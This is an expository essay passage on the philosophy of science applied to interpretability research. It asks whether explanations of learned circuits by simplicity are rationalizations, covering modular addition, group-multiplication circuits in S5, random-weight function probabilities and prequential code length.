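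Chemists once believed that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When experiments showed that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. A researcher would be doing the same thing if they found that a circuit has larger weights than its rival and then decided that only the weights in the attention layers count.

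For the philosopher Karl Popper, a hypothesis is ad hoc if someone introduces it to explain a particular difficulty and it "cannot be tested independently". By this standard, the attention-layer rule is ad hoc only if it has no consequences for other circuits. If it has such consequences, researchers can test it on those circuits. Popper thought confirmations should count only when they result from risky predictions, and simplicity claims can lead to such predictions. For example, one guess about the circuit that networks would learn for multiplying the elements of a group turned out to be wrong.

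Lipton's own argument for prediction is that scientists who already have the data may be tempted to complicate a theory to capture one more result, perhaps without noticing. They want theories that are simple and that also fit varied data, and these aims conflict. Someone who does not know the result can't make this adjustment, because she does not know which complication to add. Lipton compares her to a doctor in a double-blind drug trial, whose judgement is more reliable because he does not know which patients received the drug.

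In a simplicity explanation, adjustments made to fit the result can go into the definition of simplicity, where they are harder to spot. Each decision about layers, numerical precision or the accuracy of a description may be reasonable, but together they may determine which circuit counts as simplest.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, which means matching accidents in the data. One guard is the Akaike information criterion. It scores a model by

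log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters and a higher score is better. A model with two parameters and a log-probability of −20 scores −22. A model with eight parameters fits better, with a log-probability of −17, but scores only −25.

A complexity measure can have adjustable parameters too. Suppose a researcher defines simplicity as a weighted sum of six quantities, such as weight norm, sharpness and the number of active neurons, and tunes the six weightings until the measure favours the learned circuit in six different tasks. The six correct rankings are almost no evidence for the measure, because six free weightings can produce nearly any pattern of six rankings. A measure with nothing to adjust would have only a 1 in 64 chance of getting all six right by luck. Its success would be impressive even if the researcher chose it after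 seeing the results, unless they had tried several dozen measures and kept the one that worked.

Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny bases her theory on part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie sees everything before she proposes hers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that Penny's successful prediction adds nothing if the two theories are the same, or if we can compute and compare their Akaike scores. Her success is useful when we can't inspect the theories or how the scientists built them, because it is then a sign that she did not overfit. A reader of an interpretability paper is often in this position, since papers seldom list the definitions their authors tried and dropped.

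### Stories about how things came to be

Biologists have had a similar dispute about adaptation. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Gould and Lewontin complained that evolutionary biologists broke organisms into separate traits and proposed an adaptive story for each. When a trait seemed less than optimal, they said, biologists explained it as a compromise between competing demands, which made the flaw look like an adaptation too. Simplicity explanations can be adjusted in the same way. A researcher can call a circuit with few frequencies simple because it is short to describe, and one with many frequencies simple because no single frequency has to contribute much.

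The spandrels of the title are the tapering spaces between the arches that hold up a dome. Any dome on arches has these spaces, but in St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fill them so neatly that a visitor might think the architect designed them for the mosaics. A circuit's low score on some complexity measure could likewise be a by-product of whatever selected the circuit.

Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023) applies the biological lesson to neural networks. Saphra, who studies how language models develop, uses the phrase for methods that look only at the finished model. Some of what they find may be vestigial, like the human tailbone. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she describes neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly only to one kind of picture, such as cats. Preventing the network from developing these neurons during training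 improves its performance, even though they look essential. Someone who explained them as the simplest way to recognize a cat would be explaining something the network did not need.

She proposes repeating the analysis on several intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. She and her co-authors had found that text classifiers trained with different seeds fell into clusters that generalized differently. They suspected that training had trapped the networks in separate regions, but one cluster might have contained slower runs that would later join the other. Across the checkpoints, networks near the centre of either cluster became more closely tied to it as training went on, although some networks moved to the better cluster.

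Checkpoints saved during training help test simplicity explanations because they provide results that the researcher did not use to choose the measure. A measure picked to suit the finished network may not fit the order in which its solutions appeared. But checkpoints also give the researcher new choices, such as which moment to score and whether to measure a circuit's complexity or how fast it changes, so they are most useful when the researcher fixes the measure before looking at them.

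Saphra accepts that observation alone can't establish causes. Biologists study antibiotic resistance by exposing bacteria to antibiotics instead of waiting for resistance to appear, and causal claims about training likewise need interventions. Studying training is also limited in practice because companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints, and outsiders even more rarely see more than one training run of a large model.

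### The defence from independent theory

The strongest defence of after-the-fact explanation is that a known result can still support a theory if it wasn't used to build that theory. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit before Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it, but it still counts as evidence for the theory because Einstein did not use it to build the theory. Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, argues that what matters is whether the result was used in this way, and that the order in time is irrelevant. On this view, a complexity measure derived from an independent theory is not tuned to the circuit, even if nobody applied it until the circuit had been found.

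Two thought experiments support him. Patrick Maher imagines one person who correctly predicts 99 coin tosses and another who watches the same 99 tosses before predicting anything. Both then make the same prediction for the hundredth toss, and most people trust the first person far more. Marc Lange changes the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. The two people are then about equally credible, because anyone can see the pattern. Predicting the tosses in advance mattered in Maher's version because a theory that merely lists irregular tosses gives no reason to expect a particular result on the next one.

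Worrall also gives a precise account of what goes wrong when a researcher does use the result. The wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. To find it, a physicist can shine the light through two slits a distance d apart onto a screen at distance D, and measure the distance X from the central bright fringe to the next one. The wavelength is then

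dX / √(X² + D²).

With slits 0.1 mm apart, a screen 1 metre away and a fringe 5.89 mm from the centre, the calculated wavelength is about 589 nanometres. The measurement gives anyone who already accepts the wave theory an excellent reason to accept the 589-nanometre version of it. It gives a doubter no reason to accept the wave theory, because a different fringe spacing would only have led to a different calculated wavelength. Worrall calls this conditional support. The wave theory itself gains support when the 589-nanometre figure predicts the result of another experiment, such as one with a single slit.

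The claim that training prefers simple solutions doesn't specify a complexity measure, just as the wave theory didn't specify the wavelength before anyone had measured it. If a researcher uses the rotation circuit to choose weight size as the measure, the circuit supports weight size over other measures for people who already believe that training prefers something simple, but it gives other people no reason to adopt that belief.

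Worrall holds that a result can also fully support a theory if it follows from the theory's core idea without special adjustment. Mars, for example, sometimes appears to move backwards across the sky. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre had to add an extra circle to the planet's path to explain this. In Copernicus's system, Mars appears to move backwards when the Earth, on its smaller and faster orbit, overtakes it. Worrall credits Copernicus with a genuine prediction, even though astronomers had known about the backward motion for centuries.

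Weight size does fairly well by this standard. Under plain gradient descent, weight decay amounts to minimizing

loss + β × (sum of squared weights),

where β sets the strength of the decay. Someone who had never seen a rotation circuit could read the measure off this formula. The formula also justifies the qualification that Nanda and colleagues added last, that the general solution has smaller weights when training loss is held equal. At equal loss, the solution with the smaller sum of squares has the lower total. What looks like a late rescue therefore follows from what training minimizes.

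The derivation may not hold for transformers, because the optimizers commonly used to train them adjust the step size for each weight separately, and weight decay then need not favour the smallest sum of squares. Training may also never reach the solution with the lowest total.

A larger difficulty is that many independent theories support different measures of simplicity. A theory about compression leads to description length, one about noise in gradient descent leads to flatness, and one about weight decay leads to weight size. All of them will predate the next circuit somebody finds. A researcher who looks through them afterwards and cites whichever one fits is still choosing from a list, so the fit has a likelihood ratio close to 1, even if each theory is respectable. Citing an earlier theory justifies the choice of measure only if the theory singles out one measure for this network and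 training procedure, or if the researcher also reports the results for the other measures.

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, object that interpretability researchers typically choose their level of description arbitrarily, for example by following previous studies. Precedent is a weak reason to think the level is right, but following it can offer some protection against choosing a level because it makes the new circuit look good.

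The defence also depends on judging whether a measure follows naturally from a theory, and researchers may judge their own adjustments too kindly. The date when the measure was chosen therefore still has some value as evidence. A time-stamped preregistration shows that nobody tuned the measure to the result, whereas readers have to decide for themselves whether a derivation is convincing. An easier check would be to describe the task, the architecture and the optimizer to a colleague who has not seen the circuit, and ask which measure the theory implies.

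### When an explanation is a rationalization

Using data to arrive at a claim is not a fault in itself. The philosopher Deborah Mayo points out that a teacher who averages her students' test scores has built her claim about the average entirely from the data, and that the data support it as well as anything could. In the same way, a researcher who measures two circuits can know which has the smaller weights. The doubt is about whether weight size is the reason training produced one and not the other. An answer to that question is a rationalization if it meets four conditions:

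1. Knowledge of the circuit shaped the measure. Someone who knew only the task, the architecture and the training procedure would have had no particular reason to choose it.
2. The explanation is reversible. If training had produced the rival circuit, an equally respectable measure would have ranked that circuit as simpler.
3. The measure has no other successes. Since the researcher fixed it, it has not correctly ranked circuits in other tasks, fitted checkpoints that played no part in choosing it, or predicted what happens when someone changes the training procedure.
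4. Someone nevertheless treats the circuit as evidence that simplicity selected it.

The last condition protects conjectures, since every new hypothesis starts without other successes. The stored-facts idea of Nanda and colleagues is one such conjecture. It is easy to reverse, but they labelled it as speculation. Their appeal to weight size at least partly avoids the first condition, because weight decay is a reason to choose that measure independently of the circuit.

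An explanation can also stop being a rationalization. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the deviation. At that stage, their only evidence for the planet was the deviation it was meant to explain. The discovery of Neptune then gave their explanation support independent of Uranus's orbit.

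## What happened when researchers guessed which group-multiplication circuit was simpler?

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended the work on modular addition to a larger family of tasks in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). They had a definition of simplicity and an expectation about which circuits their networks would learn, but the expectation was wrong. Other researchers have since described the same circuits differently, ranked them by another measure, and derived an order of learning from the training process.

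### Shuffles as matrices

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into another element of the set. The rule must be associative, one element must leave all the others unchanged when combined with them, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The numbers modulo 113 form a group under addition. The 120 possible shuffles of five cards form another group, called S5, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other.

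In S5, unlike in addition, the order in which two elements are combined matters. If three cards start in the order ABC, swapping the first two and then the last two gives BCA, but swapping the last two and then the first two gives CAB.

Chughtai and colleagues gave their networks two shuffles, a and b, and trained them to output the combined shuffle ab (b followed by a). There are 120 possible shuffles, so the full table has 14,400 entries, and they trained on 40% of it. Their main network had one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and they used weight decay.

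A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. The rotations in modular addition are an example, since a 2 × 2 matrix can describe each one. The number of rows is the representation's dimension. An irreducible representation is one that nobody can split into smaller independent blocks. S5 has seven of these, including a trivial one that turns every shuffle into the number 1 and is no use for the task. The other six are:

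- "sign" (dimension 1), which is +1 for shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest;
- "standard" (dimension 4), which records where each card goes;
- "standard_sign" (dimension 4), which is the standard matrix multiplied by the sign;
- two representations of dimension 5 and one of dimension 6.

The standard representation starts from a 5 × 5 table of zeros and ones that shows where each card moves. Every shuffle leaves the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, so this direction doesn't help distinguish one shuffle from another. Removing it leaves a 4 × 4 matrix.

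In the algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues reported, the network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them to get the matrix for ab. It then multiplies that matrix by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate answer c and adds up the diagonal entries. This sum, called the character, is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when c is the right answer.

For the standard representation, the character equals the number of cards that ab and c put in the same place, minus one. The right answer scores 4, and no wrong answer scores more than 2, because two different shuffles can agree on at most three of the five cards. The sign representation can't solve the task alone, because it only separates the 60 candidates with the right sign from the 60 with the wrong one. The rotation algorithm for modular addition is a special case in which each frequency is one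 irreducible representation and the character is 2cos(w(a+b−c)).

In the main network, the sign and standard characters together accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the outputs. Removing the standard part of the product ab from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

### The guess and the result

A network can use any of these representations, alone or in combination, as long as they determine the right answer. S5 therefore has a short list of competing solutions that researchers can write down before training. Chughtai and colleagues wanted to know whether networks trained on the same task always learn the same features. If they did, simplicity seemed a natural way to explain which features they learned.

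The researchers judged a representation's complexity by the number of independent values needed to describe its matrices. For S5, this number is the square of the dimension: 1 for sign, 16 for each of the two 4-dimensional representations (standard and standard_sign), and 25 and 36 for the 5- and 6-dimensional ones. The 4-dimensional representations are the smallest that give every shuffle a different matrix, so the researchers expected networks to learn nothing above dimension 4, and to either choose arbitrarily between standard and standard_sign or learn both.

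They then trained 50 networks with different seeds. The sign and standard representations were the most common, and a typical network learned just those two. Standard_sign and the two 5-dimensional representations appeared less often, at roughly equal rates, and the 6-dimensional one never appeared.

Both parts of the guess were wrong. Networks often learned representations of dimension higher than 4, and they learned standard clearly more often than standard_sign, although the two have the same dimension. Judging simplicity by weight size would also have given the wrong prediction, because Chughtai and colleagues report that standard_sign performs better for a fixed weight norm.

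Dimension was still somewhat related to the results, since a 1-dimensional representation was among the most common and the 6-dimensional one was absent. The paper describes this as a probabilistic trend. That claim is much weaker than the original, and it was made after the results were known.

Chughtai and colleagues deserve credit for reporting that their expectation was wrong. They call their own idea naive, and one of their headings reads: "It is not the case that networks learn simple representations over complex representations." They could easily have reported only that networks favour the low-dimensional sign and standard representations, which was true, without mentioning what they had expected. Including the failed expectation gave other researchers a definite puzzle to work on.

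### A rescue or a new hypothesis?

Chughtai and colleagues also note that representations with more degrees of freedom may perform better when the overall size of the weights is held fixed. They therefore say it is unclear which representation a network would favour, "and thus which is least complex".

Taken literally, the word "thus" means that a circuit's complexity is inferred from whether networks prefer it. That would make a simplicity bias true by definition, so no result could count against it.

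On a more charitable reading, the simplest representation is the one that reaches a given loss with the smallest weights, the measure that Nanda and colleagues settled on for modular addition. This might explain why some networks learned 5-dimensional representations. But it also implies that standard_sign should beat standard, which contradicts the comparison that Chughtai and colleagues had just reported.

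They concluded only that meaningful measures of complexity may exist, without adopting this one or any other. They also didn't treat the circuits as evidence that the network had learned them because they were simple. Their remark is therefore an unfinished conjecture rather than a rationalization. Testing it would require specifying a complexity measure and trying it on another group.

### A rival account of the same networks

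In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks of the same design on the same task and reported a different algorithm, one that doesn't multiply matrices.

Suppose a neuron helps detect whether card 1 ends up in place 5. Shuffle b moves card 1 to some place, and shuffle a then moves a card from some place to place 5. Card 1 ends up in place 5 exactly when those two places are the same. The neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places. It subtracts the value of the place b moves card 1 to from the value of the place a takes a card from, so the result is zero if the places match.

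If b sends card 1 to place 2 but a fills place 5 from place 4, the result is −2 − 2 = −4. The neuron is a rectified linear unit, so it outputs zero for negative numbers too, but a partner neuron with the signs reversed outputs 4. Both neurons output zero only when card 1 lands in place 5. Detectors for all 25 combinations of card and place identify the combined shuffle by elimination.

The 24 shuffles that leave card 1 where it is form a subgroup, meaning that combining any two gives another of the 24. The 24 shuffles that send card 1 to place 5 form a coset, a shifted copy of that subgroup. Stander and colleagues found neurons that used other subgroups as well, including the even shuffles, which produce the sign representation.

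The researchers trained 128 networks on S5 and found that the great majority of neurons had inputs that were nearly constant within each coset of some subgroup. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks. They found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except for the 1×1 matrices of the sign representation.

The earlier evidence could have pointed to matrices because a network that counts shared cosets will produce outputs that match the standard character. The character counts the cards that ab and c put in the same place, which is also the number of these cosets that ab and c share. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this result.

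If Stander and colleagues are right, dimension measures the complexity of matrices that the network never multiplies. Sorting circuits by representation may also miscount them. S5 has 156 subgroups but only seven irreducible representations, and most subgroups involve more than one representation. For example, coset circuits built on the ten symmetries of a pentagon were concentrated on one of the two 5-dimensional representations in some runs and on the second in others. Chughtai and colleagues would count these as two different circuits, while Stander and colleagues say they behave identically. The choice of description can therefore change the count of how often each circuit was learned, as well as which one looks simplest. Stander and colleagues offer no complexity ranking of their own.

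### Counting neurons instead of dimensions

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both accounts describe individual neurons correctly but leave out how the neurons work together. They propose that a circuit stores a small set of vectors that the matrices of a representation only rearrange. For the standard representation, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each card, and a shuffle permutes them as it permutes the cards. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so the standard circuit needs 5 × 5 = 25 neurons.

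This suggests another measure of complexity, the size of the smallest such set. In standard_sign, an odd shuffle also reverses the vectors, so the set must contain each vector and its opposite. That makes ten vectors and 100 neurons, four times as many neurons as for standard.

| Representation | Dimension | Learned in 50 runs | Smallest set of vectors | Neurons in a complete circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
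| sign | 1 | most common, with standard | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| standard | 4 | most common, with sign | 5 | 25 |
| one 5-dimensional | 5 | less often | 6 | 36 |
| standard_sign | 4 | less often | 10 | 100 |
| other 5-dimensional | 5 | less often | 10 | 100 |
| 6-dimensional | 6 | never | 20 | 400 |

Wu and colleagues say that this ordering matches how often networks learned each representation, and that ordering by dimension does not. They present it as the answer to the puzzle Chughtai and colleagues left unsolved.

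Besides fitting the learning frequencies, the measure has the advantage that Wu and colleagues found its sets of vectors by studying the weights, not by looking for a quantity that matched those frequencies. The set sizes also have no adjustable parameters. But Wu and colleagues knew the frequencies when they proposed the measure, and dimension already accounted for much of the ordering. The measure mainly adds that networks should learn standard more often than standard_sign. A measure unrelated to training would have an even chance of getting that right, provided it separated the two at all. The order of the three representations in the middle is weak evidence, because networks learned them about equally often.

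The 6-dimensional representation may be absent simply because the networks were too small. A complete circuit for it needs 400 neurons, and the networks had 128. If the circuit didn't fit, we can't infer from its absence which representations training favors.

One result from the original paper fits poorly with the new measure. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks with 32 to 256 hidden neurons and, among those that generalized, noticed no effect of network size on which representations appeared. If neuron count determines which representations a network learns, the 100-neuron circuits should not appear in networks with fewer than 100 neurons. Small networks may use incomplete circuits, since Wu and colleagues found some networks in which pairs of vectors were missing. Or neuron count may not be the cause. Training many networks at each width and publishing how often each representation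 appeared would help to distinguish these explanations.

The explanation for group multiplication also conflicts with the one for modular addition, where researchers explained the winning circuit by its small weights. In group multiplication, the more common circuit performs worse at a fixed weight norm, and the explanation is that it needs fewer neurons. Both explanations may be true, but a general preference for simplicity predicts neither result until someone specifies which measure of simplicity applies to which task.

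### How well the reconciled account holds up

Wu and colleagues tested their description by turning it into a proof. A program builds an idealized network that follows the description exactly, then calculates how far the real network can deviate from it. If the deviation is too small to change the answer to an input, the real network must get that input right. A good description should make this proof quicker than trying every input.

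Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained on S5. It took about a third of the time needed to try every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks but nothing for roughly half. The coset description gave no useful guarantee for any network, although they acknowledge that the way they turned it into a proof may have been too pessimistic.

In some of the networks that the researchers' account fails to explain, a vector that should be the same for every neuron in a circuit varies from neuron to neuron. These networks tend to have larger weights and higher loss, which suggests that training got stuck at a poor solution. So ranking ideal circuits by weight size isn't enough to predict which solution each training run will reach.

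In networks trained to add modulo 53, Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to support the coset account, such as reversing the sign of one input's contribution. Because 53 is prime, that group has no subgroups with useful cosets, yet the interventions changed performance in the same directions. The original results were therefore consistent with the coset account but not strong evidence for it.

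McCracken and colleagues instead base a common account on "approximate cosets", their term for the sets of nearby candidates in their algorithm for modular addition. Such sets exist even when the modulus is prime, and exact cosets are a special case. They argue that the coset circuits in S5 fit this account, but leave its extension to all groups as a conjecture to be tested. Their account counts frequencies, which gives no reason to rank standard above standard_sign.

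### Deriving the order from the training process

In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) ask which representation training will pick up first, rather than starting from a measure of simplicity. Their answer involves the representation's dimension.

They generalize the task from pairs to sequences. The network receives k group elements and must output their product, so the earlier experiments correspond to k = 2. The input encodes each element as a list of numbers, and the lists for different elements are rearrangements of one another. The usual one-hot encoding has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Other encodings can make some representations stand out more than others.

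The theory assumes that the weights start extremely close to zero. Neurons then have almost no influence on the output at first, and training alternates between two stages:

1. The inactive neurons slowly turn towards whatever would reduce the remaining error fastest. Marchetti and colleagues prove that the best direction for a neuron with a fixed total weight norm lies within a single irreducible representation (or a representation and its complex conjugate).
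2. The neurons that have found this direction grow quickly and fit that representation, so the loss drops. The remaining error no longer contains it, and the other neurons begin to turn towards the next one.

The representation that wins each round is the one, among those not yet learned, with the highest score

s^(k+1) / (C·n)^((k−1)/2).

Here s is how strongly the encoding expresses the representation, n is the representation's dimension, and C is 1 for representations that use real numbers, such as all those of S5, and 2 for the rest.

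The penalty for high dimension comes from the fixed weight norm. A neuron has k sets of input weights and one set of output weights, and its usefulness depends on the product of all k + 1. With the same norm, the weight matrices in an n-dimensional representation are smaller by a factor of √n, so the product shrinks by a factor of n^((k+1)/2). The formula for usefulness also multiplies by n, which reduces the penalty to n^((k−1)/2). Each additional element in the sequence therefore multiplies the penalty by √n.

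With a one-hot encoding, s is 1 for every representation, so only the penalty matters. For pairs, a 4-dimensional representation scores 1/√4 = 0.50 and a 5-dimensional one scores 1/√5 = 0.45, an advantage of only 12%. For sequences of five, the scores are 1/16 and 1/25, an advantage of 56%. According to Marchetti and colleagues, Chughtai and colleagues found it hard to see a clear order by dimension because they had looked at pairs, where the bias is weakest.

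This explanation also came after a failed guess, but it implies that the bias should grow with sequence length, at a rate given by the formula. Anyone who knows the group, the encoding and the sequence length can calculate the order before training, with nothing left to adjust.

Marchetti and colleagues tested the prediction on the six symmetries of a triangle, a group with one useful 1-dimensional representation and one 2-dimensional representation. With a one-hot encoding shifted to average zero, the networks learned the 1-dimensional representation first. The delay before they learned the 2-dimensional one grew as the sequences went from two elements to five. The evidence is limited, and supports the direction of the effect more than its size, because the researchers also changed the scale of the starting weights between sequence lengths and used a different learning rate for pairs.

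### The encoding and the other assumptions

The encoding can reverse the order. For pairs, a 4-dimensional representation overtakes the sign representation once the encoding expresses it 26% more strongly, because 1.26 cubed is about 2, which cancels the penalty. So the theory describes the effect of dimension when everything else is equal, and doesn't imply that networks always learn low-dimensional representations first. In many of their other experiments, Marchetti and colleagues deliberately gave low-dimensional representations stronger encodings to make the stages clearer, so those runs can't test the effect of dimension.

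The proof covers networks with two layers of weights, trained on squared error from vanishingly small starting weights. It also assumes that each neuron applies a polynomial to its input, that the network trains on every possible sequence, and that neurons keep the same representation once they have grown. Marchetti and colleagues support the last assumption with experiments. They also report similar learning curves with rectified linear units on cyclic groups, the kind of group used in modular addition. Because training leaves no sequences unseen, the theory does not address the switch from memorizing to generalizing.

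The theory also doesn't explain the preference that contradicted the original guess. Standard and standard_sign both have dimension 4, so their scores are equal under a one-hot encoding. The theory requires unequal scores, so it makes no prediction about ties. The frequencies in modular addition also tie, and there the starting weights may determine which ones the network learns, as He and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues' set sizes do differ between standard and standard_sign, but they come from an analysis of finished circuits, not from a theory of how training produces them.

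### What comes first and what remains

In the theory of Marchetti and colleagues, training on squared error continues until the network reproduces the target exactly, which requires every representation that the encoding contains. A wide enough network eventually learns them all, so learning one first doesn't mean selecting it over the others. The construction that guarantees an exact solution for pairs in S5 uses 7,140 neurons, though fewer may be enough.

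The networks of Chughtai and colleagues had 128 neurons and a different task, which was only to score the right answer above the other 119. One representation can be enough for that. Weight decay also penalized keeping circuits that contributed little. These networks usually ended up with two representations, so training did select among them, but the theory doesn't model the pressures that produced this selection.

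Chughtai and colleagues say the sign representation is simpler than the others "under any reasonable definition of complexity", and their networks consistently learned it first. In the main run, it appeared after about 250 passes through the data, while the standard representation took about 50,000. Yet some networks with small hidden layers discarded sign late in training, which freed capacity for a higher-dimensional representation that generalized better.

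## Which complexity measures can be fixed before the circuit is found?

Dimension, the measure that failed on S5, can be calculated before training, but it applies only to groups. Other measures work for almost any network. One requires only the architecture and the spread of the starting weights, while another requires a trained network.

### The share of random weight settings

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of a network's weights to the function it produces. Many settings produce the same function, so each function f has a probability P(f), the share of random weight settings that produce it.

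They estimated these probabilities for a small network with seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs and one yes/no output. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. Among ten billion random networks, some functions came up repeatedly, which would almost certainly not have happened if all functions were equally likely. According to the researchers' fitted curve, about 1.1% of all weight settings produce the most common function, and the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

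The common functions were simple, as a general result about input-output maps had led the researchers to expect:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b).

Here K(f) approximates the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the map but not on f. The bound holds because common functions have short descriptions. If one weight setting in 2^20 produces f, someone who knows the architecture can identify f in about 20 bits by giving the most frequent functions the shortest codes. Describing the architecture adds a fixed number of bits. So a very complex function cannot be very common. With a = 1 and b = 0, a function of complexity 20 has a probability of at most one in a million, and one of complexity 40 at most one in a trillion.

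The bound is only an upper limit, so some simple functions can still be rare. It applies only when the map is nonlinear and much simpler than a typical function it produces, and when there are many more weight settings than functions. Even then, the argument shows only that any bias must satisfy the bound, not that a network is biased.

Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so researchers use stand-ins. The main one here is Lempel-Ziv complexity. To compute it, they write the function's 128 outputs as a string of zeros and ones and count the distinct chunks that a compression algorithm needs to rebuild the string. Valle Pérez and colleagues also tried several other measures, and these can disagree. For example, suppose one function copies the first of the seven input bits and another reports whether the number of ones is odd. Both output 1 half the time, so they have the same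 entropy, which depends only on the balance of zeros and ones. They also have the same critical sample ratio, the share of the 128 possible inputs at which flipping some single bit changes the output, because flipping the first bit always changes both outputs. But flipping a randomly chosen bit changes the first function's output one time in seven and the second's every time. Written as a list of ANDs joined by ORs, the first function needs no operations, while the second needs 64 terms.

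Valle Pérez and colleagues found that all their proxies for complexity correlated with P(f) and with one another. They say there is "nothing fundamental about LZ" and leave open which measure best captures the regularities of real problems.

### From random networks to trained ones

P(f) describes untrained networks, so it predicts the result of training only if training reaches each function that fits the data with probability roughly proportional to P(f).

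*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* tests this in ten-layer networks with the tanh activation function, where the researchers could weaken the bias toward simplicity by spreading out the starting weights. With the narrowest spread, P(f) falls by about half for every extra bit of complexity, while the number of functions roughly doubles. The two effects cancel, so a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. A slightly weaker bias would favor complex functions. If P(f) fell as 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 120 would together be about 1,000 times as common as functions of complexity 20, even though each of them would be far rarer. With the widest spread, complex functions dominated even though the simplest functions were still some 10^25 times as common as the average function.

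The researchers then predicted what trained networks would learn by multiplying the probability of each complexity level in random networks by the chance that a function at that level would fit the training data. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. With a 10% error rate and 64 examples, this probability is about 0.1%, so the function would have to appear in random networks about 850 times as often as the correct one to be an equally likely result. The predictions matched the main trends in networks trained from 1,000 different starting points, for both spreads of starting weights and for several target functions.

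This is good evidence for a bias in this small system, because the random networks had no access to the training data and the prediction could have failed. An earlier comparison by Valle Pérez and colleagues is weaker evidence. They found that trained networks closely matched a theoretical model of random ones when they assumed a wide spread of weights, but the match was much poorer with a narrower spread.

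For image classifiers, *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* reports a large gap in accuracy between random sampling and training. Its networks have weights of only +1 or −1, which makes it possible to estimate how many weight settings fit the training images and how accurate those settings are on new ones. With 30 handwritten digits as training data, a typical setting that fitted all 30 was 28.5% accurate on new digits, while gradient descent reached 58.7%. With 600 digits, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap narrowed with more data in most set-ups, though not all. So a researcher who ranks solutions by P(f) may leave out much of what the optimizer contributes, particularly on small training sets.

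Like Kolmogorov complexity, P(f) and its stand-ins depend only on a function's outputs, so they can't be used to compare the Clock with the Pizza, which both compute addition. They can be used to compare addition with a different function, such as one that memorizes the training pairs and gets the rest wrong. Even then, counting is infeasible for functions this large, so a researcher would have to rely on a stand-in or a theoretical approximation.

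### Prequential code length

Prequential coding measures how quickly a learner comes to predict a set of labels. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the inputs and the same untrained network, while only the sender has the labels. The procedure, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) sets it out, goes like this:

1. The network assigns a probability to each possible first label, and the sender transmits the true one at a cost of −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the network gave it.
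2. Both sides train their copies of the network on that example, in exactly the same way.
3. The sender transmits the second label using the updated network, and so on to the end.

The prequential code length is the total cost. Suppose a network learns two rules on separate sets of six examples, with these results:

| Example | Rule A: probability of the true label | Cost in bits | Rule B: probability of the true label | Cost in bits |
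|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Total | | 1.48 | | 3.16 |

Without any learning, either set would cost 6 bits. Rule A is simpler for this network because the network picks it up sooner.

The total includes some bits that come from the final network's remaining uncertainty about the labels. If the final network gives every true label a probability of 0.98, coding all six with it takes about 0.17 bits. Subtracting that leaves 1.31 bits for rule A and 2.99 for rule B, which Marty and colleagues treat as the description length of the final model. They reason that the receiver ends up with the trained network as well as the labels, without being sent the network's weights. This description length is the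 area between the learning curve and its final level on a graph of bits per example.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same subtraction but calls it a crude, non-rigorous estimate. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) has since proved a version of the idea: the excess code length, known as prequential regret, is at least as large as a certain description length of the trained weights. The training algorithm determines the code used for that description, because the code is based on how often the algorithm produces each set of weights.

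Real networks can be very efficient by this measure. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), Blier and Ollivier coded the labels of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in 4,100 bits, about 2% of the uncompressed size. Retraining after every example would take too long, so they retrained only at chosen points and coded whole blocks of labels in between.

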